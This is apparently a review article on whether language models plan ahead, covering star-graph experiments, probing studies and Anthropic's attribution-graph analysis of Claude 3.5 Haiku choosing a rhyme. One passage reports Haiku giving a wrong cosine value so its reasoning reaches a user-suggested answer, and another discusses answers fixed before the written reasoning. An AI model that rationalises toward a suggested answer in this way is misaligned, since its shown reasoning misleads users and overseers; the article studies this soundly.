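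Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. Each training run used 200,000 graphs of a single shape. All three networks fitted the training data on most shapes, but on new graphs they were right about as often as random guessing between the paths. To confirm that the networks were using the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the start as the first step. Except on the graphs with 20 paths, the networks followed the path through that neighbour to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

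GPT-2 Large also failed when trained on the first step alone, getting 18.9% correct on graphs with five paths. So the first step is hard to learn even without the lookup. The lookup removes the help that the later nodes could have given.

### Changing the objective or the order

Bachmann and Nagarajan emphasise that the training objective fails here, not the transformer. Their main evidence is that the same GPT-2 Large can learn the task with "teacherless" training, in which they replaced the answer in the input with copies of a dummy token, so the network had to predict all the nodes from the graph alone. In the example, the network can no longer find 4 by looking up 9, because it never sees the 9. The easiest way to find 4 is now to start from the goal, 8, and look for the node just before it. Once the network can do that, it can find 9 from 4. The later nodes therefore serve as intermediate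 steps towards the first one. In a run on graphs with five paths, accuracy did rise earlier on the later nodes.

They also had the network write the path backwards, so that each step needs only one lookup. The table gives GPT-2 Large's accuracy on new graphs.

| Graph | Guessing a path | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 4 steps | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
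| 5 paths of 4 steps | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 4 steps | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 4 steps | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 19 steps | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Teacherless training doesn't work reliably. With it, the small transformer learned only the easiest graph and Mamba learned none. Most of these failures happened because the model couldn't fit even the training data. Writing the path backwards is still next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the claim that the objective fails should be limited to text that puts a hard decision before the steps that would have made it easy.

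Later work has mostly confirmed the failure, but results on the remedies are mixed. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that, given enough data, networks trained to predict two or more tokens ahead did better than next-token networks on graphs with two paths. But in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), a network that predicted four tokens at once failed on graphs with five paths. The only network that solved them perfectly was also trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several objectives for predicting extra tokens made next-token prediction significantly worse, though its own method, which predicts the network's next internal state, did not.

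Even dropping the left-to-right order doesn't always solve the problem. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in hidden tokens in any order, so they could start from the goal. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) reports eight training runs of one such model, each with a different random starting point. Some runs solved the star graph and others got stuck. The paper attributes the failures to guessing forwards from the start of the path.

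Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem affects stories. A late revelation is easy to predict once the clues are in the text, so a model may learn to write revelations without learning that the author had to decide on them before placing the clues. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

A couplet has a similar structure. The words "His hunger was like a starving" make "rabbit" easy to predict, so the loss on "rabbit" may do little to reward preparing for it. The opening words, "His hunger", correspond to the first step in the star graph because they are easier to predict if the model has already narrowed down the rhyme. Partial progress doesn't help in the star graph, but it should help a little in a couplet, since even a vague representation of a hungry animal would make "hunger" slightly easier to predict.

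### A transformer that traces trees backwards

Ordinary next-token training can also teach a network to find paths. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters on 150,000 random binary trees of 16 nodes. The input listed a tree's connections, then a goal at the end of a branch, then the root, and the network had to write the path from the root to the goal. It got the whole path right on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

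They then worked out how. Suppose the path is 1→6→2→9 and the network, having just read the root 1, must predict 6:

1. The first layer copies each parent to the position of its child, so the position of the 9 in "2→9" now also contains the 2. It also copies the goal, 9, to the current position.
2. In the second layer, attention at the current position finds the connection that leads to 9 and copies its parent, 2.
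3. The third layer does the same with 2 and gets 6.
4. The fourth layer does the same with 6 and gets 1, which is where the path now stands. The next node must therefore be 6.

Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. The network uses one layer for setup and five for climbing the tree, so it can cover five steps. To test this account, they replaced the output of the attention component in a given layer with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the output encodes only which node that is, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. Ordinary patching shows that an activation matters, and this test also shows roughly what it represents.

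For longer paths, the network uses positions that hold no information relevant to the task, such as commas, as working memory. Those positions trace other parts of the tree upwards in parallel, and the last position joins these partial paths. Replacing the activations at the working-memory positions had no effect on paths of up to four steps, almost none at five, and a large effect beyond that. When this isn't enough, the network uses a heuristic that favours children of the current node that aren't dead ends.

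The commas look like a case of pre-caching. A comma in the list of connections comes before the goal, so the causal mask leaves the network with no information about the goal at that position. The network still traces part of the tree there, and the result is useful only later, if the path to the goal runs through that part.

So next-token training can produce a network that represents later tokens and depends on those representations to choose the current one. This refutes the next-token-only reading as a claim about what such training can produce, but not as a claim about any particular language model. Brinkmann and colleagues say it is unclear whether large models use similar mechanisms. Their analysis covers only inputs that list the tree's connections from the leaves up to the root, though preliminary checks on other orders looked similar.

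The trees most likely worked when the stars didn't because a tree requires decisions at many distances from the goal. Wherever a node on the path has two children, the network has to choose between them, and knowing the path so far doesn't settle the choice. Close to the goal, the choice needs only one or two lookups, which are easy to learn, and each extra level adds one more. In a star, the only real decision is at the maximum distance. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* uses a binary-tree task for the related reason that revealing earlier nodes doesn't give away the next one.

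Networks can also write out intermediate steps instead of using more layers. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) studies the same kind of tree task in single-layer transformers, which first write out the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it.

### How deep a look-ahead training can discover

Bachmann and Nagarajan reported complete failure on star graphs, but the shortest paths they tested had four steps. Xu and colleagues' small transformer also failed at four steps. It succeeded at three, and Xu and colleagues present this as contradicting Bachmann and Nagarajan's result, though the two sets of results are closer than that suggests.

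The network also failed at four steps when it was made wider or given 16 or 32 layers instead of eight. Four lookups in a row don't need 32 layers, so the difficulty must be in learning the procedure rather than having the capacity to run it. The course of training also suggests this. The network first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, then either jumped to almost perfect accuracy or began memorising the training graphs, with little in between.

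Large pretrained models behaved similarly, except that they handled more branches. On five-step graphs, fine-tuned GPT-4o was almost perfect with two, three, five or ten branches but at chance with four. Qwen3-32B succeeded with four and five branches and failed with two, three and ten. That pattern is hard to explain by the graph's difficulty. It makes more sense if training is a search that only sometimes finds the procedure.

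Xu and colleagues got the small transformer further by first teaching it to write out the backward steps and then gradually removing them from the text. It learned to solve six-step graphs with two branches perfectly in a single pass. The success of small transformers trained on mixtures of shallow and deep problems also suggests that the architecture allows much deeper look-ahead than training at a single depth produces. The limit of five steps for fine-tuned models is uncertain because cost restricted the fine-tuning of GPT-4o to 100 examples per type of graph. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would help much but can't rule it out.

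Ordinary text contains both short and long dependencies, so it is presumably more like the mixtures than like star graphs of a single depth. What a network prepares for does seem to depend on its data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) estimated how much information a network's activations share with tokens it will produce later. In networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction, the activations shared a comparatively large amount of information with later steps on a path-finding task. On text generated from a formal grammar, the shared information was mainly about the next few tokens. Like a probe's accuracy, this measure doesn't show that the network uses the information.

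## Reading later words out of earlier activations

Researchers test whether a trained language model's activations contain information about later words by recording an activation, letting the model continue the text, and training a probe or other decoder to predict the later text from that activation. They have tried to predict the next few tokens, the coming paragraph, general properties of a response, and the answer at the end of a chain of reasoning. The decoders usually beat their baselines, which is evidence that some activations represent more than the next token. It is much weaker evidence of planning, partly because some baselines are easy to beat.

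### Two to four tokens ahead

In an early attempt, Pal, Sun and colleagues (*Future Lens*, 2023) measured how well a single activation in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, predicts the tokens the model will produce two, three and four places later. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The activation at "in" has to support a prediction of "New", and the experiment tests whether it also contains information about "York" and "City".

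Linear probes on a middle layer of GPT-J matched the model's own choice of the second token about 25% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which guesses from counts of which token tends to follow which. Pal and colleagues did much better when they transplanted the activation into GPT-J while it was processing an unrelated prompt, so that the model's remaining layers did the decoding. With a prompt made of ten trained vectors instead of ordinary words, accuracy on the second token rose above 48%. On names that span several tokens, accuracy was 44% for the second token, 42% for the third and 37% for the fourth.

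These figures probably overstate how much one activation contains. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours easy text. The transplant method also puts the correct intervening tokens into the input. When the model has to produce "York", it has the word "New" as well as the transplanted activation, and it could often predict "York" from "New" alone. A stricter baseline would give GPT-J the same prompt and the same intervening tokens, but no transplant.

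Accuracy on the second token was 26% where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where that probability was above 90%. So the method works best where the continuation is nearly certain. However, decoding worked best from middle layers for the second token and from the last layer for the immediate next token. This difference is harder to explain by predictable text, and it suggests that the two kinds of decoding use different information.

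Exact words can be read from earlier activations only a short distance ahead. On general text, the linear probes in *Where's the Plan?* did no better by eight tokens ahead than guessing from overall token frequencies.

### Properties of a whole response

A model might represent the general shape of a response without representing its exact words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used eight open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, half of them tuned to follow instructions. Small neural-network probes then had to predict six properties of the response:

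- its length in tokens
- the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem
- which of four animals the model would introduce into a story
- which of five options it would choose after explaining its choice
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question would be right
- whether it would judge a factual statement correctly

The experiment excluded stories in which the animal was one of the first two words, so the probe could not succeed just by reading off the next token. Predictions of length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values in the instruction-tuned models and more weakly in the others. On the remaining properties, the probes beat chance, which was 25% for the animals, 20% for the five options and 50% for the last two. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on another of the same kind, though less well. Within each model family, the larger models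 gave better results.

Dong and colleagues define response planning as this kind of success, so by their definition the models plan. But someone who had read only the prompts could also beat chance. A question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem calls for a longer answer than a question about the capital of France, and a complicated maths problem needs more steps than a simple one. The relevant comparison is therefore with a classifier given only the prompt's text. Success on a second dataset doesn't replace that comparison, because complicated problems need more steps there too.

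Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. These estimates were far worse than the probes' predictions, and the base models' estimates barely correlated with the real lengths. The researchers conclude that the activations hold planning information that the models can't fully access. That may be right, but the probes were trained on many actual lengths, while the models had at most a few examples in the prompt.

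For the animals and for the correctness of answers, probe accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again near the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the models outline the response first, then write more locally, and return to the outline as the text makes it clearer. But the dip doesn't show that a model has dropped a plan, because later positions can still read the activations at the end of the prompt, so the model doesn't have to copy the plan to every new token.

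### The coming paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover whole paragraphs. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write multi-paragraph texts and recorded its activations at the blank line between paragraphs. They decoded these activations in two ways. In the first, they used a linear map to convert the activations into a vector that SONAR, a separate model for compressing and reconstructing text, could expand into a paragraph. In the second, they transplanted the activations into a copy of Llama whose prompt contained only a blank line, and the copy then wrote up to 128 tokens.

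The table compares the results with the model's original paragraph. Similarity is the cosine similarity between vectors representing the two texts' content. Another language model judged the subject and the details.

| What the decoder had | Similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| The paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 | – | 17% |
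| Activations, by transplant | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Activations, by linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| All the preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The linear map was better at recovering the subject than the transplant, which sometimes missed it but sometimes recovered specific details. Overall, the activations gave about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens. This is compatible with probes failing at eight tokens ahead in general text, because a paragraph's subject persists well beyond the point where its exact words can be predicted.

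Pochinkov and colleagues had less success when they decoded an outline of the whole response from activations at the end of the prompt. The outline matched the response's actual subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal details with the response in only 24%.

Pochinkov and colleagues also looked at when the information appears, using Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. They transplanted activations from tokens around the blank line between the two paragraphs and measured how closely the resulting text resembled the second paragraph. Average similarity was 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. Based on this, they call the model "relatively myopic". The timing also fits the breadcrumbs explanation from the previous section, because at the blank line the next token is the first word of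 the new paragraph, and knowing the subject helps to predict it.

### Answers before the written reasoning

A model's final answer may be set before it writes out any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests this by using linear probes to predict the answer from activations at the last token before the reasoning begins, in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reports each probe's AUC. For a question with two possible answers, this is the probability that the probe scores a random case of one answer higher than a random case of the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

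| Task | Lowest AUC of the five models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| Social | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.808 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 |

Logical deduction was also the task where the models did worst without written reasoning and improved most with it. The paper infers that the models compute the answer to this task while writing. For the other tasks, the simplest explanation is that a single forward pass was enough to work out the answer.

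Even a nearly perfect AUC doesn't show that the early answer determines the final one. A model could detect an anachronism as soon as it has read the question, then reach the same answer again from the reasoning it writes. Separating these possibilities requires an intervention, so *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* also uses its best probes to steer the models.

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) decodes the final answer partway through the reasoning of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS. Linear probes on single positions did little better than chance, but attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each position, succeeded on new questions. So information that one kind of probe misses may still be present, spread over several tokens. However, a probe that reads more positions needs more checking, because the reasoning written so far may already state or strongly suggest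 the answer. The probe may also rely on how far the reasoning has progressed. For this reason, *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), which classifies whether a model has made a final guess at each sentence boundary, restricts its probe to a few recent sentences.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) predicts whether the model's answer will be right, not which answer it will give. A probe could do this only by detecting which questions are easy, but the study still found a signal of correctness within the first few tokens of reasoning after balancing the sample for difficulty. Dong and colleagues balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers in their test of correctness, but their probe could still have relied on question difficulty.

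### Information that is present, predictable or used

Hanna and Ameisen object to treating any of this decoding as planning. Besides the series 0, 2, 4, 6 from the first section, they give the example of a model that always outputs the same token. A probe could perfectly predict that model's output any number of tokens ahead, even though there would be nothing to plan.

Information about a later word is *present* in an activation if a probe can recover it from that activation. It is *predictable from the prompt* if one could make the same guess from the text alone. It is *used* if changing it changes what the model writes. The "10" in the even-number series may be present at "4" and is certainly predictable, but the model can output "6" without using it.

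Dong and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. A perfect predictor would therefore need only the prompt and the model's weights. In practice, researchers can only test whether the activations allow better predictions of the response than a reasonably simple classifier makes from the prompt's text.

Another problem is that chatbots usually sample their tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. The activations at the end of the prompt are identical in every run, even if one run produces a story about a fox and another a story about an owl. Those activations can make a fox more likely, but they can't determine which animal the story will be about. Dong and colleagues accept that greedy decoding may miss such differences and suggest training probes to predict a distribution of outcomes.

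Transplants come closer to testing whether the model uses the information in an activation. When the activation at a blank line makes a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt write about Mayan architecture, the model's layers must be able to use what the activation contains. In the original run, though, the model also had access to all the text before the blank line and may have taken the subject from there. Pochinkov and colleagues acknowledge that more research is needed on how far the signals they found cause the model's output.

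### Swapping the activations that predict an animal

In an appendix, Hanna and Ameisen ran an intervention on the animal in the story, one of Dong and colleagues' six properties. They took the first sentences of 1,000 short children's stories, asked models to continue each with one sentence that introduces a new animal, and kept the cases with the four most common animals. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, probes at the end of the prompt worked about as well as in the original study, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.6 to 0.7. Scores were near 0.6 for the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen-3 and below 0.5 for the other sizes.

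Then they paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. They replaced the activations at the last token of the first prompt with those from the second, at every layer at once, and let the model write. This overwrote all the activations the probe had used. If those activations determined the animal, the story should contain the animal from the second prompt.

It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model tested. In most cases the animal didn't change. Llama-3 responded more than the Qwen models, but not by enough to alter the conclusion.

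The likely explanation is that the story's first sentence affects both the activation and the animal. A story that opens beside a pond may lead the model to represent a frog at the end of the prompt, and separately to choose one when it reaches the noun, because it can still attend to the opening. The activation would then predict the animal without causing it, so changing the activation wouldn't change the animal.

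The swap does not rule out planning. It changed only the last position of the prompt, so a plan held at earlier positions would have survived. Hanna and Ameisen also note that if several features carry the plan, an intervention has to change all of them. They still think planning is unlikely here, because the words before the animal are so generic. In one continuation, "a small, curious fox" darts into a garage. Many other animals are small and curious, so the model could write those words without planning for a fox.

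The other five properties have not been tested this way, and the result for the animal may not hold for all of them. An explanation that comes before a multiple-choice answer has to lead to that answer, so an answer chosen early would affect the wording of the explanation. Similarly, a rhyme chosen early would affect the words leading up to it at the end of a couplet. Yet even for rhymes, *Where's the Plan?* decoded the coming rhyme at the line break in several models but found only one, Gemma-3-27B, whose rhyme depended on the activation at that position.

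## How Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme before writing the line

The couplet about the carrot comes from a March 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues went beyond decoding. They traced the word "rabbit" back to features that were active at the line break, changed those features, and recorded what Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, wrote instead. Researchers who train a probe must decide in advance what to look for, whereas Lindsey and colleagues first translated much of the model's computation into features and then looked for the ones that had contributed to "rabbit".

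### A readable substitute for the MLPs

The neurons inside an MLP are hard to interpret because a typical one responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, get around this with a cross-layer transcoder. This auxiliary network learns to reproduce the output of the model's MLPs using features. Each feature belongs to one layer. It reads the residual stream there, and it can add to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. At layer 3, for example, the activations of the features are

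a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃ x₃)

where x₃ is the residual stream, E₃ is a matrix of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's imitation of the third MLP's output then combines features from the first three layers:

ŷ₃ = D₁₃ a₁ + D₂₃ a₂ + D₃₃ a₃

Training adjusts the weights E and D to minimise the squared difference between the imitation and the real output, summed over the layers, plus a penalty of λ · tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ) for each feature i. Here dᵢ is the vector of feature i's output weights, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features, so the transcoder learns to use few of them.

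The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, and Ameisen and colleagues estimate that about a hundred are active at any one token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it promotes, so a label such as "rabbit" is a human interpretation.

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model, which doesn't always produce the same text as Haiku. The researchers therefore build a local version for each prompt. It copies the attention patterns from Haiku's run and adds an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLPs', so its output on that prompt matches Haiku's exactly. It may still compute that output by a different mechanism, and a later section covers how faithful such replacements are in general.

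### How to read an attribution graph

When the attention patterns and some rescaling steps inside the network are held fixed, the input to a feature is the sum of the strengths of the connections, called edges, that reach it from other features. The strength of an edge is the activation of the feature it comes from times the weight between the two features.

As an invented example, a feature for the "-it" sound might have an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "rabbit" feature, so that edge contributes 1.5. If the other edges into the "rabbit" feature add up to 0.7, its total input is 2.2, and the "-it" feature supplies about two thirds of it.

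An attribution graph shows these edges for one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software removes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain. Researchers then group similar features by hand until the diagram is small enough to print. The "rabbit" node in the published diagram is one of these groups.

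The error terms have no interpretation, so whatever passes through them stays unexplained. The graph also doesn't explain how the model computes its attention patterns, because it takes them as given. It can show that information moved from the line break to "starving", but not why the model attended to the line break from "starving".

Lindsey and colleagues use a graph to form hypotheses about Haiku, then test them by changing features in Haiku itself. They finished labeling and grouping the features before measuring the effects of these changes. Their technique holds activations at the altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the agreement between graph and experiment in the earlier layers. They therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

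### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line about the carrot. Haiku wrote the second line by taking its most probable token at each step. Anthropic says the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. The result may not have surprised them all equally. In VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, co-author Joshua Batson says he would have guessed that the model thinks ahead in various contexts.

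Instead of the parallel paths they expected, the researchers found that an important part of the route to "rabbit" ran through the line break:

1. Features on the word "it" activate features for rhymes with the sound "eet", "it" or "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break.
3. At "starving", these candidates feed a group of features that promote saying "rabbit".
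4. That group raises the probability of "rabbit" as the next token.

Lindsey and colleagues say the content of the first line also helps select the candidates, which is consistent with "rabbit" following a line about a carrot. The full graph also contains features for words with the "ab" sound of "grab". One feature in the last layers makes "rabbit" less likely and the fragments "ra" and "bit" more likely. The researchers suspect that it regulates the model's confidence but are unsure.

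The "rabbit" features at the line break appear to be the same ones active when Haiku reads the word "rabbit" in ordinary text, so the features themselves don't mark the word as the end of a line. They could equally mean that rabbits are relevant to what comes next. Only the interventions test whether the features affect the ending.

Lindsey and colleagues see the two candidates as a sign of planning, because the model is considering alternatives and not just predicting its own output. But this is weak evidence of look-ahead, since "rabbit" and "habit" could both be active just because they rhyme with "grab it". A single word is also unusually easy to plan, since the model already has features for it. Lindsey and colleagues point out that more complex plans can't each have a ready-made feature, and they leave open how a model would represent them.

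### Suppressing and injecting words at the line break

To suppress a feature, Lindsey and colleagues usually set it to minus ten times its normal value, which goes well beyond removing it. (Their example about state capitals used minus two.) To inject a feature, they set it to between 5 and 15 times its normal maximum. For the poem, they made all the changes at the line break and ran two tests. In one, the second line was already written as far as "starving" and Haiku only had to finish it. In the other, Haiku wrote the whole line, 500 times for each intervention. The table gives the most common endings they report.

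| Change at the line break | Ending after "His hunger was like a starving" | Ending when Haiku wrote the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3% | it 30%, several others at 1% each |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3%, red 2% |
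| Suppress the "-it" sound | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5% | blabber 5%, grabber 4%, bar 3% |
| Suppress the "-it" sound, inject "-ee" | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5%, be 3% |

When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" with most of the line already written, Haiku almost always wrote "habit" instead. The "habit" features stayed at 98% of their normal level, so "habit" was already a candidate before the suppression. "Like a starving habit" makes little sense, so the remaining candidate at the line break must have influenced the last word more than the meaning of the words before it did.

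With both candidate words suppressed, no ending reached 10%, though the most common one, "crab, it", rhymes fairly well with "grab it". Haiku can evidently still produce a rhyme when neither word is available at the line break, perhaps by choosing one while writing the line.

Injecting "green" made the line hard to finish, since it already said "like a starving". Haiku sometimes reached "green" by first adding a noun for something that can starve, as in "gremlin green" and "rat's green". Even with only one or two words left to write, it adjusted them to reach the new ending.

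The tests on sounds support the second step of the graph. Suppressing the "-it" features brought both candidate words below 10% of their normal level, although the technique itself may cause some of that drop. The line endings are less informative. After "like a starving", Haiku still named an animal, and when the researchers injected an "-ee" sound, it mostly named one that ends in that sound. Haiku could have chosen "chimpanzee" at the line break, or it could have reached the last word, read the sound from the line break, and picked an animal to match. The second would be improvisation with a remembered rhyme, so the interventions on words are better evidence that Haiku had chosen a word in advance.

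### Writing the whole line again

Without any intervention, only 22% of the sampled lines ended in "rabbit", so the choice seems less settled than the couplet suggests. Haiku sampled its tokens at random, so the activations at the line break could only make some endings more likely than others. The words that followed narrowed the options, and by "starving" the probability of "rabbit" had risen to 81%.

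Suppressing "rabbit" cut its share from 22% to 2%, as expected. But "habit" also fell, from 34% to 26%, which is more than chance would usually produce with 500 samples. Lines ending in the word "it" became more common instead, such as "So with his beak, he quickly nabbed it". So when Haiku was free to choose its opening words, "habit" was not the natural substitute that the other test suggests. Perhaps some of the "habit" lines also depended on the "rabbit" features, since one of the unmodified examples is "A rabbit's most desired habit".

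About a third of the lines ended in "it" with no intervention, and about a third still did when both candidates were suppressed. These lines don't seem to need either candidate at the line break, but the experiment doesn't show whether Haiku planned them in some other way.

The strongest whole-line result came from injecting "green", after which 73% of the lines ended in that word. Most of the lines lead sensibly up to it, as in "freeing it from the garden's green". A few use "green" earlier and end in "red" or "sheen", so the injected feature also partly set the line's topic.

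Some of these interventions also changed how the line began. The published examples from the two conditions that suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" all start with a lowercase letter, and nine of the twelve start with "de", as in "delighted" and "debating". The examples from all the other conditions start with a capital. Suppressing two rhyme words shouldn't have this effect, so the strong suppression probably also disturbed Haiku's prediction of the next token. That makes the exact percentages in those rows less trustworthy. But this disturbance doesn't explain why the lines with the injection end in "green", because the lines without it had the same odd openings and ended differently.

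### Steering one position at a time

Lindsey and colleagues also tried the intervention at each token in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit", injecting "green", and measuring how likely Haiku was to end the line with "green". The intervention worked only at the line break.

If the model were improvising, the injections should have had an effect only just before the rhyme, roughly the opposite of what happened. The result also rules out the simpler explanation that a "green" feature makes the model more likely to write "green" wherever it is active. The feature affected a word seven words later when injected at the line break, but had no effect when injected closer to that word.

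Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features is less informative at other positions, because those features were active only at the line break. Injecting "green" could in principle have worked anywhere, so its failure elsewhere is evidence that the line break matters. Lindsey and colleagues ran this comparison on one couplet with one injected word, so it doesn't establish that the line break is the planning site in every poem, let alone in every model.

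### Writing towards the rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues also tested for backward planning by drawing a second graph for "like", the first word after "His hunger was". The graph contains the same "rabbit" features at the line break. They promote features that are typically active before comparisons such as "like a", and these in turn raise the probability of "like". Features for the approaching end of a rhyming line also contribute.

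The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" at the line break and let Haiku continue from "His hunger was". It wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". Both the ending and the words leading up to it changed, which matches the pattern for forward and backward planning together in the first section's table. The result also meets the stricter test of Nainani and colleagues.

Haiku wrote "like" partly because of an internal representation of "rabbit", a word that came three words later and had not yet appeared in the text. This is enough to refute the next-token-only reading for this prompt. It would be enough even if "rabbit" was only the topic, as a sceptic could still argue, and a model that is representing rabbits tends to write comparisons with animals.

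Lindsey and colleagues describe a second case of working backwards, in which the user supplies the target. They asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down, and said they had worked out by hand that the answer was 3. Haiku can't easily compute that cosine. It wrote that the cosine was about 0.6, which gives exactly 3 when multiplied by five. The real value is about 0.76. When the researchers suggested a different answer, Haiku's answer changed with it. When they replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can work out, it gave the correct answer of 4 even though they had suggested another number.

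Maar and colleagues count this kind of rationalising as evidence of implicit planning, because the model must already represent the suggested answer when it writes its reasoning. It does seem to be backward planning, but the prompt supplied the target, so unlike the couplet, it isn't evidence that Haiku sets its own targets.

### Injections in 25 other poems

Almost everything so far concerns one couplet. To check for a broader effect, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 isn't a whole number, the figure presumably covers both words in each poem, or 35 successes out of 50.

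One of the poems begins "Boxes of books, a reader's delight". Haiku's own second line ended in "might", but with "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit". The words "hop and bounce" are a good sign of backward planning, because they prepare for a rabbit that a poem about books would otherwise have no reason to mention. In other successes, the injected word looks more tacked on to the end, as in a line about a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the successful lines for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the injection seems to supply a concept and not always an exact word.

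None of these endings rhymes with the first line, so the injected target overrode the rhyme. We'd expect this if Haiku normally rhymes by choosing a target at the line break and then writing towards whatever target is there. The 70% figure doesn't estimate how often Haiku sets a target itself. The study's detailed suppression tests address that more directly, but they all come from the carrot couplet.

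### How often the method finds a plan

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, which is the closest we have to an estimate of how often Haiku plans its rhymes. They suggest that the transcoder may have failed to capture these features in the other half, in which case Haiku might plan nearly every rhyme. They also suggest that Haiku may not always plan, and if so it might improvise as often as it plans. Swapping the whole activation at the line break in those poems would help to decide between these explanations, since that doesn't depend on the transcoder having the right feature.

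Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the method's success rate across all kinds of prompts, including ones that have nothing to do with planning. They published cases that had worked, which they describe as existence proofs and a biased sample. The couplet can therefore show that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme in advance, but not that it usually does. Even for the successful cases, the researchers say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic adds that a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

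Outsiders can't rerun these experiments on Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights. They can explore the interactive graphs Anthropic published and judge whether the labels seem reasonable, but they can't make a graph for another poem. They also can't repeat an intervention at a lower strength, which they would need to do to check the odd openings.

Researchers can apply the same method to other models with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library that builds attribution graphs and changes features in any model with suitable transcoders. Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have published replications and extensions of the attribution-graph work on Neuronpedia. Researchers have since tested the carrot couplet on Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model, and got a different result, which a later section describes. But Maar and colleagues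 report planning circuits in open models that are similar to those in Haiku.

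## Steering and patching rhymes in open-weight models

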